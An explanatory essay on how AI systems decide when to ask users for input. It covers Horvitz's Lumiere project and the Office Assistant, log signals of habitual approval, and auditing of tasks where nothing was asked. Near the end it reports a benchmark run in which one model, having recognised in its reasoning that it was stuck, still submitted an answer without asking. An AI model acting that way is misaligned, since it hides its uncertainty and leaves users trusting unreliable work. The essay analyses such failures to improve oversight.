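Amershi and colleagues write that eight of their 18 guidelines map to Horvitz's principles. Judging by the wording, these are the ones on timing, social norms, invocation, dismissal, correction, scaling back when in doubt, remembering recent interactions and learning from behaviour. They left out his principle of choosing actions in light of costs, benefits and uncertainty because it concerns the model behind the interface, which an inspector can't see. A product could therefore meet every guideline and still ask far too often.

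### The Office Assistant

Microsoft had already shipped a product that didn't follow that principle. The Office Assistant, an animated character that offered help in Office 97, grew out of a Microsoft research project that began in 1993. *The Lumière Project*, a 1998 conference paper by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, describes a prototype for Excel that used a Bayesian network to estimate what the user was trying to do and whether they would welcome help. The evidence included pauses, searches through several menus, undone actions, the user's experience and the words of any typed question.

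Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* describes versions of the prototype that offered unrequested help only when the probability that the user wanted it passed a threshold. Users set the threshold with a slider marked "bother me less" and "bother me more". The offer appeared in a small window that didn't take over the keyboard and closed with a short apology if ignored.

The shipped Assistant used the Bayesian models to interpret questions and context, but only when users called on it. Microsoft replaced the part that decided when to interrupt with a fairly simple set of rules for showing tips unasked. Horvitz writes that his group worried this would distract people, and hoped later versions would use the probabilistic method and windows that users didn't have to close.

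Horvitz's own design lost out, and he gives no data on how people received the tips, so his account doesn't show that the original design would have annoyed people less. A lack of testing isn't the obvious cause of the annoyance either, since he reports over 25,000 hours of usability studies for Office 97 as a whole.

The project's early experiments suggest that how often users accept help can be a misleading measure of success. Experts in another room watched people use Excel and typed advice onto a second screen, while the users believed it came from an experimental help system. When the advice was wrong, users often took it seriously and tried out the feature it mentioned. The experts then assumed they had guessed the users' goals correctly and gave more of the same advice. A system that learns from accepted suggestions could reinforce its own wrong advice in the same way.

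### Signs of failure in use

Once a system is in daily use, its logs can show when users dismiss questions without reading them. A 30-word question takes 7.5 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a user who closes it after one second hasn't read it. Many such dismissals suggest that the questions come too often or at bad moments, and the system shouldn't record them as a considered "no".

Approval given by habit is harder to spot, because it looks like agreement. Suppose 5% of an agent's proposed actions are wrong. A user who caught every mistake would approve 100 in a row less than 1% of the time, so a run that long is suspicious. Another clue is that the user approves deleting a folder as quickly as opening one. If approval has become a habit, waiting for it delays the agent without providing a real check, so the developer should have the agent ask for fewer approvals and keep them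 for actions that are hard to undo.

Repeated questions are easy to count by searching each session for an earlier answer to the same question. They usually point to a fault in the system's memory, and raising the threshold for asking would only hide it.

A system does the most harm when it fails to ask about an ambiguity with serious consequences, and this failure also leaves the least evidence. In one HiL-Bench run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer even when it could have asked. Corrections, undone actions and repeated requests reveal some of these failures, but only the ones users notice.

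Someone also has to audit tasks in which the system asked nothing. The sparing policy in the example asked nothing in 80 tasks and got six of them wrong. A check of 20 of these tasks, chosen at random, would find 1.5 of the mistakes on average, but about one time in six it would find none. Where a single mistake can do serious harm, the audit should cover more tasks and start with those where the most is at stake.
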